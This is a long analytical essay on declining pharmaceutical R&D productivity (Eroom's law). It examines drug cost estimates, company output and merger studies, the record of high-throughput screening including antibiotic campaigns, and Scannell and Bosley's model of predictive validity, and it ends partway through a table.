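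Even so, a constant percentage bias moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If companies had always overstated their R&D spending by half, the true cost of a drug would be a third lower than the estimate in every year, but it would have grown at the same rate. The same is true of tax relief that always covers the same share of spending.

A bias in the cost estimates creates a false trend only if it grows over time. For example, companies may have gradually labelled more of their work on existing products as R&D. In the 1991 survey, this work made up about 16% of their R&D budgets. If that share had risen to 40%, the share spent on new drugs would have fallen from 84% to 60%, exaggerating the rise in cost per new drug by a factor of 1.4. This would account for only about half of one halving in the number of new drugs per dollar of R&D, which has halved more than six times.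 Public funding could bias the trend in the other direction. If companies came to rely more on public laboratories, the full cost of a new drug rose faster than the companies' own spending on it.

DiMasi's series gives a partial check on the slope, because he and his colleagues used much the same method each time. After inflation, the capitalised cost rose 2.5-fold between the 1991 and 2003 studies and by nearly the same factor between the 2003 and 2016 studies. The average drug in the 2016 study won approval about 24 years after the average drug in the 1991 study, so the cost grew by almost 8% a year and doubled about every nine years, which closely matches Eroom's law. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same companies supply the industry's spending totals, but the trend also appears when economists follow individual drugs and link each one to its own costs.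 The cost of capital fell slightly between the last two studies, so it cannot explain the latest increase.

Lower success rates explain more of the rise in clinical cost per approval than higher spending per candidate does. Between the 2003 and 2016 studies, the share of drugs entering trials that reached approval fell from 21.5% to 11.8%. That drop alone would multiply the clinical cost per approval by 1.8. The actual increase in cash terms was 2.6-fold, so spending on each candidate that entered trials must have risen about 1.4-fold.

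More recent figures suggest slower growth. Deloitte's estimate of the cost per drug rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. US consumer prices rose by nearly half over the same years, so if Deloitte has not already adjusted for inflation, the real increase was about 50%, or a little under 3% a year. Mulcahy and colleagues also found little change in the real cost of a patient-month between 2014 and 2019. Both results fit the flattening of Eroom's law after 2010.

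Laboratory costs are the part of these estimates most directly relevant to high-throughput screening, and they rose. Multiplying DiMasi's laboratory cost per approval by the success rate gives the laboratory spending per compound that entered human trials, including spending on compounds that never reached trials. In 2013 dollars, this was about $27 million in the 1991 study, $34 million in the 2003 study and $51 million in the 2016 study. The compounds in the 2016 study entered trials between 1995 and 2007, when companies had widely adopted mass screening. Although each test had become much cheaper, companies spent about 50% more per candidate than in the 2003 study, and each candidate was roughly half as likely to succeed.

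Laboratory costs are the least certain part of the estimates. DiMasi and colleagues inferred them from company budgets, and companies may draw the line between research and development differently. The estimate by Sertkaya and colleagues is not an independent check, because they calculated laboratory costs using a ratio from DiMasi's 2016 study.

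## Company records: spending, mergers and output

Industry totals could hide a few companies that kept improving while the rest got worse. Bernard Munos, then at the drug company Eli Lilly, checked this in 2009 by crediting each of the 1,222 novel drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 to the company that won the approval. By then more than 4,300 companies were working on new drugs, but only 261 organisations had ever won an approval, and 21 of those accounted for half the total. Merck had the most, with 56, followed by Lilly with 51 and Roche with 50.

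When Munos plotted each company's running total of novel drugs against time, the lines for these three were almost straight. Less productive companies had shallower, more ragged lines that were still roughly straight. Each company seemed to keep its own rate for decades. Even Merck averaged slightly less than one novel drug a year, while many large companies thought they needed two or three to meet their growth targets.

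### A steady rate with random timing

The yearly counts fitted a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If the average is m events a year, the chance of exactly k events in a given year is

P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) ÷ k!

Merck's 56 drugs in 59 years give an m of about 0.95. For those 59 years, the formula predicts about 23 years with no new drug, 22 with one, 10 with two and 4 with three or more. Even a company whose research never changed would have stretches without a new drug and years with several, and its managers could easily mistake these for the results of their decisions.

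The same randomness makes a moderate improvement hard to see. At Merck's rate, a company produces 9.5 drugs in a typical decade, give or take about three. A reform that made it 25% more productive would raise that to 11.9, well within the normal range. So Munos went too far when he concluded that nothing companies had done in sixty years had affected their output. His data do rule out large gains. From 1970 to 2008, R&D spending by PhRMA's members grew by 12.3% a year, or about 8% after inflation, which amounts to a roughly 20-fold real increase. If the output of the big companies had grown even a quarter as much, their lines would have curved sharply upwards.

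Munos credited each drug to the company that won its approval, even if another company had discovered it, so the straight lines are weaker evidence about companies' own research than they seem. A company whose own research was failing could keep its line straight by buying drugs discovered elsewhere. The early counts are also uncertain. A list compiled at the time has about 360 approvals from 1951 to 1962, while the FDA's later records, which Munos used, have 227. With the higher figure, the industry's output would have started higher and then fallen.

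Munos also found that the industry's expected output rose and fell with the number of companies, which explained 95% of the variation. He suggested that more companies might spread knowledge faster. But he calculated expected output by adding up individual companies' rates, so the close match with their number is partly a result of the method.

Small companies have produced a growing share of novel drugs. Large companies produced about 75% until the early 1980s and about half, on Munos's smoothed figures, by 2004–2008. At that time, large companies were spending about $50 billion a year on R&D, compared with $28 billion for biotechnology companies. This suggests that small companies got more drugs per dollar, even counting the thousands of small companies that never got a drug approved. Their choice of rare diseases, which need smaller trials, may explain some of the difference.

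### What happens after a merger

Several of the largest drug companies grew through a series of mergers in the late 1980s and 1990s. The economist Patricia Danzon noted in NBER's *Research Summary* (2006) that companies often justified these deals by economies of scale and scope in research, marketing and administration, that is, savings from doing more of the same thing and from doing different things together.

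Munos compared companies' output before and after 30 mergers, using at least ten years of data for each period. Total expected output went from 12.0 to 11.8 drugs a year among large companies and from 1.6 to 2.6 among small ones. He summed up the overall effect as "1+1=1", meaning that two companies together produce only as much as one did before. That is right only if the earlier totals exclude the companies that were bought. If they include both partners, mergers between large companies left output almost unchanged.

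Comparing a company's output before and after a merger can mislead, because companies with weak pipelines are more likely to merge. Suppose a company expects its output to halve and buys another to prevent this. If output then holds steady, the merger appears to have had no effect, although it prevented the decline. If output falls, the merger appears to have caused a decline that was already coming.

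Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson (2007), in *Mergers and acquisitions in the pharmaceutical and biotech industries*, studied 383 firms from 1988 to 2001. Large firms merged when their patents were about to expire and their pipelines had gaps, while small firms mostly sold themselves because they were short of money. To account for these differences, the study used a propensity score, which is each firm's estimated chance of merging given its finances and products, and compared merged firms with unmerged ones that had been about equally likely to merge. Large firms that merged had similar changes in sales, staff, R&D spending and market value to those that did not. This evidence suggests that mergers neither greatly helped nor greatly harmed research at large companies.

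*Mergers and Innovation*, by Carmine Ornaghi, an economist at the University of Southampton, compared the yearly growth of companies that merged in 27 large deals from 1988 to 2004 with that of large companies that did not merge. By the end of the third year after the deal, the merged companies' R&D spending was an estimated 20% lower, and their number of new patents more than 40% lower, than if they had grown at the other companies' rates. Patents per dollar also seemed to fall, but that estimate was too imprecise to rely on. The results were worse when the two companies had worked on similar chemistry, which is also when companies were most likely to merge.

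To check for weak pipelines, Ornaghi compared the companies before their deals and found no significant difference in patents per dollar or in the share of revenue spent on research. He then adjusted for each company's market value relative to its sales, since investors should already have marked down a company with poor prospects, and his main results held. In the 2009 published version, he also matched companies by propensity score. None of these methods can correct for bad news that only the managers knew.

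In *How mergers affect innovation*, Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019) applied propensity score matching to mergers between competing European drug companies. Patenting and R&D spending fell substantially at the merged companies and their rivals. The drop at rivals was more than 20% within four years, according to Fierce Pharma's *It's official pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers*. The mergers may have discouraged the rivals, or a shortage of good ideas in the field may have led some companies to merge and all of them to cut research.

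Patents and spending are also poor measures of drug output. A company can drop minor patents without losing anything that would have helped a patient. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* (Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues, 2025) uses drug launches instead. Launches are a more direct measure, but they come so long after a deal that many other things will have changed.

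In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects, rather than companies, before and after any change of owner. They asked whether some buyers acquire a rival's drug in order to stop it. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project aimed at the same kind of disease and working in the same way. After a deal, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue than other acquired projects.

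Overlapping projects had developed at the same pace as others before the deal, which is evidence against the idea that this gap arose because they were weaker. The gap also appeared when the acquired company had only one drug, so buyers were not just picking the best of several. It was concentrated among buyers that had few competitors and years left on their own patents, and so had the most to lose from a new rival. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 5.3–7.4% of acquisitions were of this kind, and that preventing the harm would raise the industry's rate of project development by a little over 4%. Even if approvals per dollar rose by as much, that would offset only about seven months of Eroom's law. Preventing the harm might also discourage some start-ups, whose founders hope to sell to a large company.

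John LaMattina, who ran research at Pfizer until 2007, described in a 2011 article how mergers can unintentionally damage research. Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, Pharmacia in 2003 and Wyeth in 2009. LaMattina accepted that such deals could make business sense in the short term but thought their effect on research was devastating. Work slowed for months while managers compared the two companies' projects, and Pfizer closed laboratories and lost experienced scientists. He had a motive to blame the deals rather than the research he had managed. Still, his account fits Ornaghi's finding that mergers between similar companies did worst, because such companies have the most duplicate laboratories to close.

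### The case for large research organisations

Rebecca Henderson and Iain Cockburn obtained internal records from ten large drug companies and counted important patents from each research programme. They found in 1996 that larger research efforts were more productive, partly because of economies of scale and partly because companies with varied programmes could apply what they learned in one to another.

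This conflicts with the merger studies less than it first appears to. A company that has built up several research groups over decades may benefit from having them talk to each other, while a company that buys a competitor has to combine two groups that already do much the same work. Desyllas and Hughes (2009) list other possible advantages of size, such as spreading fixed costs and risk across many projects, but note that most studies of acquisitions found neutral or negative effects on research. Henderson and Cockburn also compared large programmes with small ones facing the same science, so large programmes could have had the advantage every year even as programmes of all sizes needed more money per drug over time.

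### The "throw money at it" explanation

In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues offered three reasons why companies kept spending on research when more spending did not produce more drugs. The first was that research had been very profitable for decades. Companies could not tell which part of their spending had produced the profits, since results took ten years or more and depended heavily on luck, so cutting anything seemed dangerous.

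Another reason was the race to be first. If a drug will sell $1 billion a year, launching it a month earlier brings in about $80 million more before the patent expires. A company may therefore be sensible to spend an extra $50 million to finish the trials a month sooner, but this does not increase the number of approvals. Races can also draw in several companies where one would have been enough. If the first to succeed will earn $6 billion, six companies with equal chances could each justify spending almost $1 billion.

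Managers may have treated a large budget as a sign of status. Scannell told Lubroth that the tendency to respond to problems by spending more had probably changed somewhat since returns began to fall.

Direct evidence for these motives is thin. Ornaghi cites a 1994 study by Cockburn and Henderson that tested for races by checking whether companies raised their research spending in response to their rivals. After Cockburn and Henderson accounted for events that affected every company, the connection was weak. This result counts against races explaining most research spending, but it is little evidence about the rush to finish trials.

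If much R&D spending was wasteful, companies should have been able to cut their budgets after 2010 without losing drugs. Pfizer reduced its R&D spending by more than a quarter between 2010 and 2013. Approvals across the industry rose in those years, but most of the drugs approved had entered trials before the cuts. Any damage should have appeared around 2020 or later, and approvals averaged nearly 48 a year from 2021 to 2025.

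This is weaker support for the explanation than it seems, because the industry-wide cuts were small. Spending by PhRMA's members fell by about 4% in 2011 and was back above its 2010 level by 2013. Even if every dollar had been productive, a 4% cut would have reduced approvals by only about two a year. Pfizer cut much more deeply, but a company that gets about one drug approved a year would then expect roughly seven approvals in a decade instead of ten, a difference that could easily arise by chance. AstraZeneca also cut spending, but it changed how it chose projects at the same time, so the effects of the two changes on its later improvement can't be separated.

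Mergers are another rough test because they often lead to spending cuts. In Ornaghi's data, patents fell at least as much as spending. If the companies had been cutting waste, patents should have fallen less than spending. Disruption from the mergers may have caused some of the decline, so this evidence is not conclusive either.

### More projects, but no more drugs

If projects succeed or fail independently, running more of them should bring proportionally more drugs. A company that starts ten trial programmes a year, each with a 10% chance of approval, will get one drug a year on average, and with thirty it will get three. If output per company stayed constant, then companies added few programmes, the extra ones were less likely to succeed, or something else reduced the odds for all of them.

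Companies seem to have used much of the extra money to spend more on each programme. When they did greatly increase the number of things they tried, they mostly did so by testing more compounds in the laboratory. If the additional compounds had led to many more good candidates, or to much better ones, output per company should have risen unless something cancelled the gain.

Parallel projects also help less when they depend on the same idea. A company that backs ten compounds against ten unrelated targets, each with a 10% chance of working, has a 65% chance of at least one success. If all ten compounds act on one target, and that target has a 10% chance of being the right one, the chance of at least one success is at most 10%. Even if several of the compounds worked, the company would probably launch only the best one.

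In 2010, more than 3,000 molecules were in development, but the 12 largest companies won only six approvals, according to In Vivo. A single year's total is weak evidence, because if those companies normally won nine approvals a year between them, they would get six or fewer by chance about one year in five.

Like the industry totals, company counts cannot show whether managers spent badly or good opportunities became scarcer. Both explanations produce the same straight line.

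Munos found that companies doing essentially the same work had very different rates of output, so management may well matter. But lasting differences in how well companies are run cannot explain why costs rose at nearly all of them. The shared cause could be harder diseases or stricter trials. It could also be a shared mistake, since companies hire from each other, use the same consultants and adopt the same methods.

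## What high-throughput screening delivered

People who suspect that drug companies made a shared mistake usually point to high-throughput screening, because nearly all the large companies adopted it within about ten years. It changed which compounds they tested first and how much they learned from each test.

### How chemists worked before

A project team in the 1960s or 1970s might make about 1,000 compounds in five years. It tested each one in several ways, often in living tissue or whole animals, and the chemists used the results to decide what to make next.

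James Black, a pharmacologist at the British company ICI, developed the beta blocker propranolol in this way. He wanted to treat angina, the chest pain that comes when the heart needs more oxygen than its blood supply can deliver, by shielding the heart from adrenaline. Nobody had isolated the protein that adrenaline acts on, but pharmacologists had inferred that such receptors existed from how different tissues responded to related compounds. Scannell told Lubroth that he thought the assay was a chunk of beating guinea pig heart. A compound that scored well was therefore already known to get into heart tissue and change how it behaved.

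Black then moved to Smith Kline & French, where from 1964 he looked for a drug to reduce stomach acid. Chemists altered histamine, one of the body's signals for releasing acid, and their colleagues gave the variants to anaesthetised rats and measured their stomach acid. They went through about 200 compounds in the first four years without finding a useful blocker. The first one they tried in people, burimamide, was too weak to take by mouth. The next, metiamide, lowered the white-cell counts of a few patients. The chemists replaced the part of the molecule they suspected of causing this, and the result, cimetidine, went on sale in 1976 and became one of the world's best-selling drugs.

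Brian Warrington, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on Eroom's law, worked with Black on these drugs. Scannell recalls that the team did some of the optimisation in live animals, where a single experiment could show how strongly a compound cut acid, how long it lasted in the body and what side effects it had. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but the chemists could see at once when a gain in potency had made something else worse. Even so, metiamide's effect on blood cells came to light only in patients.

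### From a thousand compounds to a million

By the 1980s, biologists could put the gene for a human protein into other cells and make the protein in bulk. A company could then choose its target first and test compounds on the pure protein in small plastic wells.

Pereira and Williams (2007), in *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening*, describe how mass testing began at Pfizer in 1986. The company had been testing fermentation broths for useful natural substances. Its scientists replaced the broths with synthetic compounds and tested 800 a week on 96-well plates, rising to 7,200 a week by 1989. By about 2000, the fastest automated laboratories could run 100,000 tests a day on plates with 384 or 1,536 wells. Testing a million compounds would have taken 24 years at Pfizer's first rate, under three years at its 1989 rate and ten days at 100,000 a day.

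Smaller wells also used less protein and less of each compound. According to the 2012 paper, the cost of testing a compound library against a protein had fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s.

Combinatorial chemistry supplied many of the extra compounds, but the early libraries contained a lot of large, greasy molecules that the gut absorbs poorly. In 1997 Christopher Lipinski and colleagues at Pfizer published the "rule of five", a set of limits on size, greasiness and hydrogen bonding that most drugs taken by mouth meet. Companies used it to decide which compounds to buy and keep.

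Once a screen had produced hits, chemists improved them, at first mainly by making them bind more tightly. Cheap laboratory tests then checked how well the compounds dissolved and how fast liver enzymes broke them down. Tests in diseased animals came later. Chemists still worked in cycles of designing, making and testing compounds, but they now started from compounds that had passed one narrow test.

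Critics of the shift to high-throughput screening (HTS) often treat three separate claims as one: that HTS finds no drugs, that it did not make the industry more efficient, and that it displaced something better. Each claim needs different evidence. All three look most convincing in the search for antibiotics.

### Seventy campaigns against bacteria

In 1995 scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium. This let companies look for genes that many harmful bacteria need to survive and that people lack, and screen for compounds that block the corresponding proteins. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, 2007) describes how GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) examined more than 300 genes and ran 70 screening campaigns over seven years. All but three of the campaigns used isolated targets, with up to 500,000 compounds in each. The work produced 16 hits and five leads, but no broad-spectrum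 compound worth testing in people.

GSK's 70 antibacterial screening campaigns produced five leads, a success rate of 7%. Vallance (2014), who then ran drug research at GSK, compared this with four leads from 62 screens at Pfizer and an industry average of 80% across all diseases. That average may be too high. Another estimate puts the antibacterial yield four to five times lower than in other fields, which would make the usual rate about 30%.

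Other companies had much the same experience. AstraZeneca ran 65 campaigns, according to Bradford's *48,015 → 0* (2024). Tommasi, Brown and colleagues reviewed AstraZeneca's work in *ESKAPEing the labyrinth of antibacterial discovery* (2015) and named getting compounds into bacteria as a major obstacle. Payne and colleagues also counted more than 125 screens on 60 targets at 34 companies, and none of the screens led to a credible development candidate. Karen Shaw told a National Academies workshop that "genomics has not revealed new targets that gave us new drugs."

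Compounds that blocked the proteins were easy to find, according to *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013), but few of them could get into living bacteria in sufficient amounts. Gram-negative bacteria were the hardest to get into because they have a second, outer membrane and pumps that push foreign molecules back out. A test on pure protein could not detect this problem because it contains no membrane or pumps. The rule of five probably made things worse, because companies had filled their collections with compounds that fit the rule, and antibiotics tend not to.

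In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues contrast these campaigns with the discovery of the first sulfa drug. Gerhard Domagk, at Bayer, tested dyes on streptococci both in culture and in infected mice. In 1932 one dye protected the mice although it did nothing to the bacteria in culture, because the mouse's body converts it into the active substance. A screen on an isolated bacterial protein would have rejected this dye. Chemists later improved the dye to make Prontosil. Lewis thinks Domagk probably tested no more than several hundred dyes, while the collections that companies screened decades later held about ten million compounds in all.

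The comparison is somewhat unfair to the later screens. People remember Domagk's search because it succeeded, and a fair test would also count the small screens of the time that found nothing. Prontosil was also useful against a fairly narrow range of bacteria, while GSK wanted drugs that would kill many kinds. Scannell and colleagues reply that companies found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s, using tests Domagk would have recognised.

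Most of those drugs came from a method that the microbiologist Selman Waksman introduced in the 1940s. Screeners took microbes from soil, placed them with test bacteria and looked for clear patches where the bacteria had failed to grow. This method produced the major classes of antibiotics within about twenty years. Screeners then found fewer new antibiotics because they kept finding substances they already knew. When companies turned to HTS for antibiotics in the 1990s, they were replacing a method that had once worked better than HTS but was by then largely exhausted.

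More recent screens have gone back to live bacteria, with mixed results. The non-profit Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership tested 48,015 compounds on highly resistant strains of two Gram-negative species. It had chosen most of the compounds for properties that should help them get into such bacteria and stay there. According to Bradford, the screen gave two confirmed hits and no leads. These species are among the most difficult, and one screen is weak evidence, but the result suggests that the missing membrane was only part of GSK's problem. Good antibacterial compounds may also be rare in drug companies' collections. Bradford notes that the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline is the only antibiotic approved since 2000 that came from a screen of any kind.

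### Drugs that began as screening hits

Outside antibiotics, HTS has found drugs. In the mid-1990s Bayer and the biotechnology company Onyx screened about 200,000 compounds against Raf, a protein that helps drive the growth of many tumours. They pursued a weak hit, and chemists made many variants of it, partly by combinatorial methods. This led to sorafenib, which blocks Raf at a concentration nearly 3,000 times lower than the hit did. The FDA approved it for kidney cancer in 2005. Its benefit there probably comes largely from blocking other proteins, which tumours use to grow blood vessels, rather than from blocking Raf.

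Maraviroc, for HIV, and eltrombopag, for low platelet counts, also started as screening hits. Macarron, Banks and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research*, used such successes to defend the method. They rejected the charges that HTS had contributed to the fall in productivity and stifled creativity. They presented it as one tool among several, needed most for finding new kinds of chemical structure. Many of them worked for companies with large screening departments. Their examples refute the claim that HTS finds no drugs, but cannot show how often it works, because that would also require a count of the campaigns that failed.

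Two studies of first-in-class drugs, which work in a way no earlier drug did, seem to reach opposite conclusions about which discovery methods mattered. Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, identified 75 such drugs among those the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008. Of the 50 that were small molecules, 28 came from phenotypic screening, which chooses compounds by their effect on a cell, tissue or animal, and 17 came from target-based work. Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann (2014), in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*, extended the period to 2013 and found 113 first-in-class drugs. They traced 78 to target-based work and eight to phenotypic screening.

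Part of the difference comes from the five extra years, which added drugs from projects that had begun when companies relied more heavily on targets. Eder's team also included 33 biologics in the target-based total, while Swinney and Anthony counted biologics separately. But even among small molecules, Eder's team counted 45 target-based drugs.

The phenotypic count depends more on definitions. Swinney and Anthony called a discovery phenotypic if it relied on a compound's visible effect when nobody knew how the compound worked. Eder and colleagues used the term only for tests of large numbers of compounds without a chosen target. They put 25 drugs in a separate "chemocentric" group because chemists had developed them by modifying compounds whose effects were already known. Together, the chemocentric and phenotypic groups contain 33 drugs, close to the 28 in the earlier study. Both studies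 therefore found that many new kinds of drug came from chemists who followed an effect in living systems rather than a target. Eder and colleagues mainly denied that this work resembled modern screening.

Ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug that the FDA approved in 2002, shows how hard such cases are to classify. Chemists at Schering-Plough were designing compounds to block an enzyme called ACAT. Some of their compounds barely affected the enzyme but lowered cholesterol in hamsters. The chemists used the hamster results to guide their work, and other scientists at the company identified the protein that ezetimibe acts on only after the drug had reached the market. Drugs that did block ACAT later failed in every trial against clogged arteries that Scannell and colleagues cite.

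Neither study measures efficiency, because neither counts the projects that failed. If nine-tenths of all projects were target-based and produced 70% of the first-in-class drugs, the remaining tenth would have been almost four times as productive per project. If only half of all projects were target-based, those projects would have been more than twice as productive as the rest. The studies are also about target-based drugs, which do not always come from HTS. Chemists may start with a natural substance that binds the protein, or with a competitor's drug.

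In *Where Do Recent Small Molecule Clinical Development Candidates Come From?*, Brown and Boström (2018) traced the starting points of 66 clinical candidates described in a leading chemistry journal in 2016 and 2017. Known compounds were the starting point for 43%, and HTS of a general collection for 29%. In an update covering 2018 to 2021, Brown (2023) found 59% from known compounds and 21% from general screening. The fall in the share from screening could be due to chance, given the sample sizes. The samples also include only work that companies chose to publish, and some of the "known compounds" may descend from a rival's earlier screen. Even so, HTS appears to supply the starting points for between a fifth and a third of candidates, which makes it a useful source but not the main one.

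In the 2018 study, more than half of the candidates looked very different from their starting compounds. Most of the work of turning a hit into a drug therefore still happens after the screen, in the design-make-test loop.

### Whether screening raised efficiency

Cheaper screening could never have saved much money directly. Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, modelled a typical large-company pipeline with a cash cost of $873 million per approved drug. Finding hits accounted for $24 million of this, less than 3%, and lead optimisation for $146 million. The old teams had tested hundreds of compounds and the new ones tested a million, so the lower cost per test mostly paid for more tests. It did not cut the cost of finding hits from $240 million to $24 million, which would have been a real gain.

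Only candidates that did better in patients could have produced a large gain. The table shows the share of drugs entering human trials that were approved, according to the studies already described.

| Period | What the period refers to | Source | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Entry into Phase I | Filipova and colleagues | 10.3% |
| 1970–1982 | First test in people | DiMasi and colleagues (1991) | 23% |
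| 1980s | Entry into Phase I | Filipova and colleagues | 20.5% |
| 1983–1994 | First test in people | DiMasi and colleagues (2003) | 21.5% |
| 1995–2007 | First test in people | DiMasi and colleagues (2016) | 11.8% |
| 2010s | Entry into Phase I | Filipova and colleagues | 9.2% |
| 2014–2023 | Trials in progress | Citeline | 6.7% |

Scannell et al. (2012) wrote that the odds of a small-molecule drug getting through trials had stayed more or less constant for fifty years, but Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When quality beats quantity*, wrote that success rates had fallen since the 1970s. The choice of starting date explains much of the contradiction. Success rates were nearly the same in the 2010s as in the 1960s, but they fell by roughly half if the comparison starts in the 1970s or 1980s.

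The later statement has better support. The low figure for the 1960s comes from small surveys, and companies at that time started human trials after much less testing than they do now. DiMasi's success rates and Citeline's both fell over the years they cover. Comparing levels between the two series is risky because DiMasi's team followed each drug from a sample of large companies, while Citeline combines pass rates for programmes at companies of all sizes. But none of the sources shows success rates rising in the decades after companies adopted HTS.

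The sharpest fall in DiMasi's figures came among drugs that entered trials between 1995 and 2007, but HTS was not necessarily the cause. A compound usually needs several years of laboratory work before it enters trials, so many of those from the late 1990s must have come from projects that began with older methods. Companies were also moving into diseases with lower success rates, such as cancer. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence that HTS brought no large improvement than that it did harm.

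Companies usually find biologics without screening a chemical library, which makes them a useful comparison. DiMasi and colleagues reported in 2010 that, among drugs that big companies had discovered themselves and first tested in people between 1993 and 2004, 32% of large molecules reached approval, against 13% of small molecules. Later surveys show a narrower gap. Antibodies have natural advantages that could explain the difference, because they usually bind one protein and little else and so cause fewer unexpected side effects in the liver or heart. But they are also the most target-centred drugs, since their makers nearly always begin with a chosen protein. Their record is hard to reconcile with the idea that choosing a target first was the whole mistake.

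DiMasi's estimates of laboratory spending show no gain from HTS either, but HTS may still have prevented a steeper decline. If medicinal chemists were running out of good starting points, new ones from screening could have kept approvals steady when they would otherwise have dropped. Nobody can measure that effect without a comparison group of similar companies that did not adopt HTS.

### The brute-force bias

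The brute-force bias is mainly a mistaken belief about what the new methods could do, rather than a fault in the equipment. Several things could have encouraged companies to expect too much.

A screening library of a million compounds covers only a tiny fraction of the possible chemotypes, which are families of molecules with the same core structure. The 2012 paper cites estimates of between 10^26 and 10^62 chemotypes. Even on the lowest estimate, the library contains one compound for every 10^20 families. A collection also holds many near copies of compounds from old projects, so its effective size is smaller than its compound count.

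Low coverage cannot be the whole objection to screening, because Black's chemists covered far less. They did better because they used each result to decide where to look next. A fixed library contains the same compounds whatever the first test shows, and results begin to guide the search only when chemists start to modify the hits. A million tests can still supply a good starting point, but the number of tests is a poor guide to how close that starting point is to a drug.

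Screening for one property first can also discard many of the useful compounds in a library. Suppose, for simplicity, that a drug needs five properties, one of them potency, and that a random compound has a one-in-ten chance of each, independently of the others. A library of a million would then contain about ten compounds with all five. If a company screens only for potency and takes the hundred most potent compounds forward, each has a one-in-10,000 chance of having the other four properties, so the chance that the hundred include even one of the ten is about 1%.

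Chemists can repair some of the missing properties later, which is why real projects do better than this. But Scannell told Lubroth that early target-based teams often optimised for potency first and ended up with compounds that were very bad in other ways, which they could not fix when the compounds reached more realistic tests. For example, adding greasy groups to a molecule often makes it bind more tightly, but also makes it dissolve less well and stick to other proteins. Cimetidine's chemists measured several of these properties in the same animal, so they had less opportunity to pursue potency while the other properties got much worse. Companies learned from this and began checking solubility and breakdown by the liver much earlier, so the criticism applies most strongly to the 1990s.

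Success stories probably strengthened the bias by leading people to overestimate an approach's chances. Scannell and colleagues describe how two cancer drugs, trastuzumab in 1998 and imatinib in 2001, helped turn the whole field towards drugs against single cancer-driving proteins. Both were highly successful, but had barely survived arguments over funding inside their own institutions. By 2018, only about 5% of American patients with advanced cancer could expect to benefit from an approved drug of this general kind. Drugs against another such protein, the IGF1 receptor, failed in a series of expensive trials, and researchers said little about why.

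Drugs often bind many proteins, as sorafenib does, so even an accurate account of how a drug was discovered can mislead about why it works. People usually credit an approved drug's success to its target. Scannell thinks that some of these accounts are "creation myths", and that unrecognised effects on other proteins may matter more than companies suppose.

Managers also had better information about speed than about quality. A screening department could report its cost per test every month, but the company might wait ten years to learn whether the tests had picked good drugs. Scannell and colleagues suspect that companies therefore accepted fast, cheap methods without noticing that the results had become worse at predicting what would happen in patients. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly historical examples, since hardly anyone measured how well the old and new tests predicted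 human results.

### Whether it displaced something better

High-throughput screening almost certainly set some projects back. A team with a good animal test for drugs that lower stomach acid or cholesterol would have given up a great deal by starting with an isolated protein instead. Ezetimibe, discovered in the 1990s, shows that testing compounds in animals could still produce a new kind of drug when chemists were willing to rely on it.

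But the approach needs a quick and reliable sign that a compound is working, and many diseases lack one. Acid secretion and heart rate respond within minutes, whereas depression and Alzheimer's disease develop slowly and have poor animal models. By then, the best quick tests were mostly no longer commercially useful. If the remaining diseases had no good animal test, screening against a protein may have been the best option available, even though it was worse than Black's method.

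Testing compounds on living cells and animals did not guarantee success. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute routinely screened compounds on two mouse leukaemias, and in 1985 it switched to 60 lines of human cancer cells. According to Scannell and colleagues, these fast-growing cells helped researchers find and refine drugs that cure some childhood leukaemias, Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer. The same drugs did much less for most patients with advanced cancers, whose tumours often grow more slowly and are harder to kill. This was brute-force screening decades before companies adopted high-throughput screening, and it had the same weakness when the test cells did not resemble the patient's disease.

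Where a realistic test can be run at high throughput, companies can combine Black's methods with robotic screening. For hepatitis C, chemists screened large collections on cells in which the virus's genetic material could copy itself, which helped them find drugs that cure the infection. Scannell and colleagues see a similar opportunity in newer antibacterial screens, which test very large numbers of compounds on live bacteria and give early clues about how the active ones work.

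## A model of search: why a better test can beat a larger search

The chemists who worked on hepatitis C had a test that was both realistic and fast, but companies more often have to choose between the two. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) built a mathematical model to compare the value of testing more candidates with that of testing them better.

### How the model works

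Each candidate has a test score, Y, and a true value, R, which is how well it would do in patients. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average and follow a normal distribution. The correlation between them, ρ (rho), is the test's predictive validity. The test ranks candidates perfectly if ρ is 1 and no better than chance if ρ is 0.

A candidate passes if its score reaches a threshold, y\*, and is good if its true value reaches another threshold, r\*. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of passing candidates that are good:

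PPV = P(Y ≥ y\* and R ≥ r\*) ÷ P(Y ≥ y\*)

Raising y\* makes the test stricter, so the company has to test more candidates for each one that passes. A threshold of 2.32 standard deviations passes one candidate in 100, and 3.09 passes one in 1,000. Scannell and Bosley therefore treat strictness and throughput as the same thing, since a company that can test ten times as many compounds can be ten times as selective. The other threshold, r\*, is largely outside the company's control. It rises when regulators demand more or when the existing drugs are good, which makes good candidates rarer.

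Candidates with a score of y have an average true value of ρ × y. If ρ is 0.4, a compound that scores 4 standard deviations above average in the test is typically 1.6 standard deviations above average in patients. The rest of its score comes from chance, or from properties that raise the test score without helping patients.

### A worked example

Scannell and Bosley do not give the following example, but it follows from their assumptions. Suppose a company tests N candidates and develops the one with the highest score. The expected true value of that candidate is

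expected true value = ρ × m(N)

where m(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a normal distribution. It is about 3.24 for a thousand draws, 4.38 for 100,000, 4.86 for a million and 5.30 for ten million.

| Predictive validity (ρ) | Best of 1,000 | Best of 100,000 | Best of 1 million | Best of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
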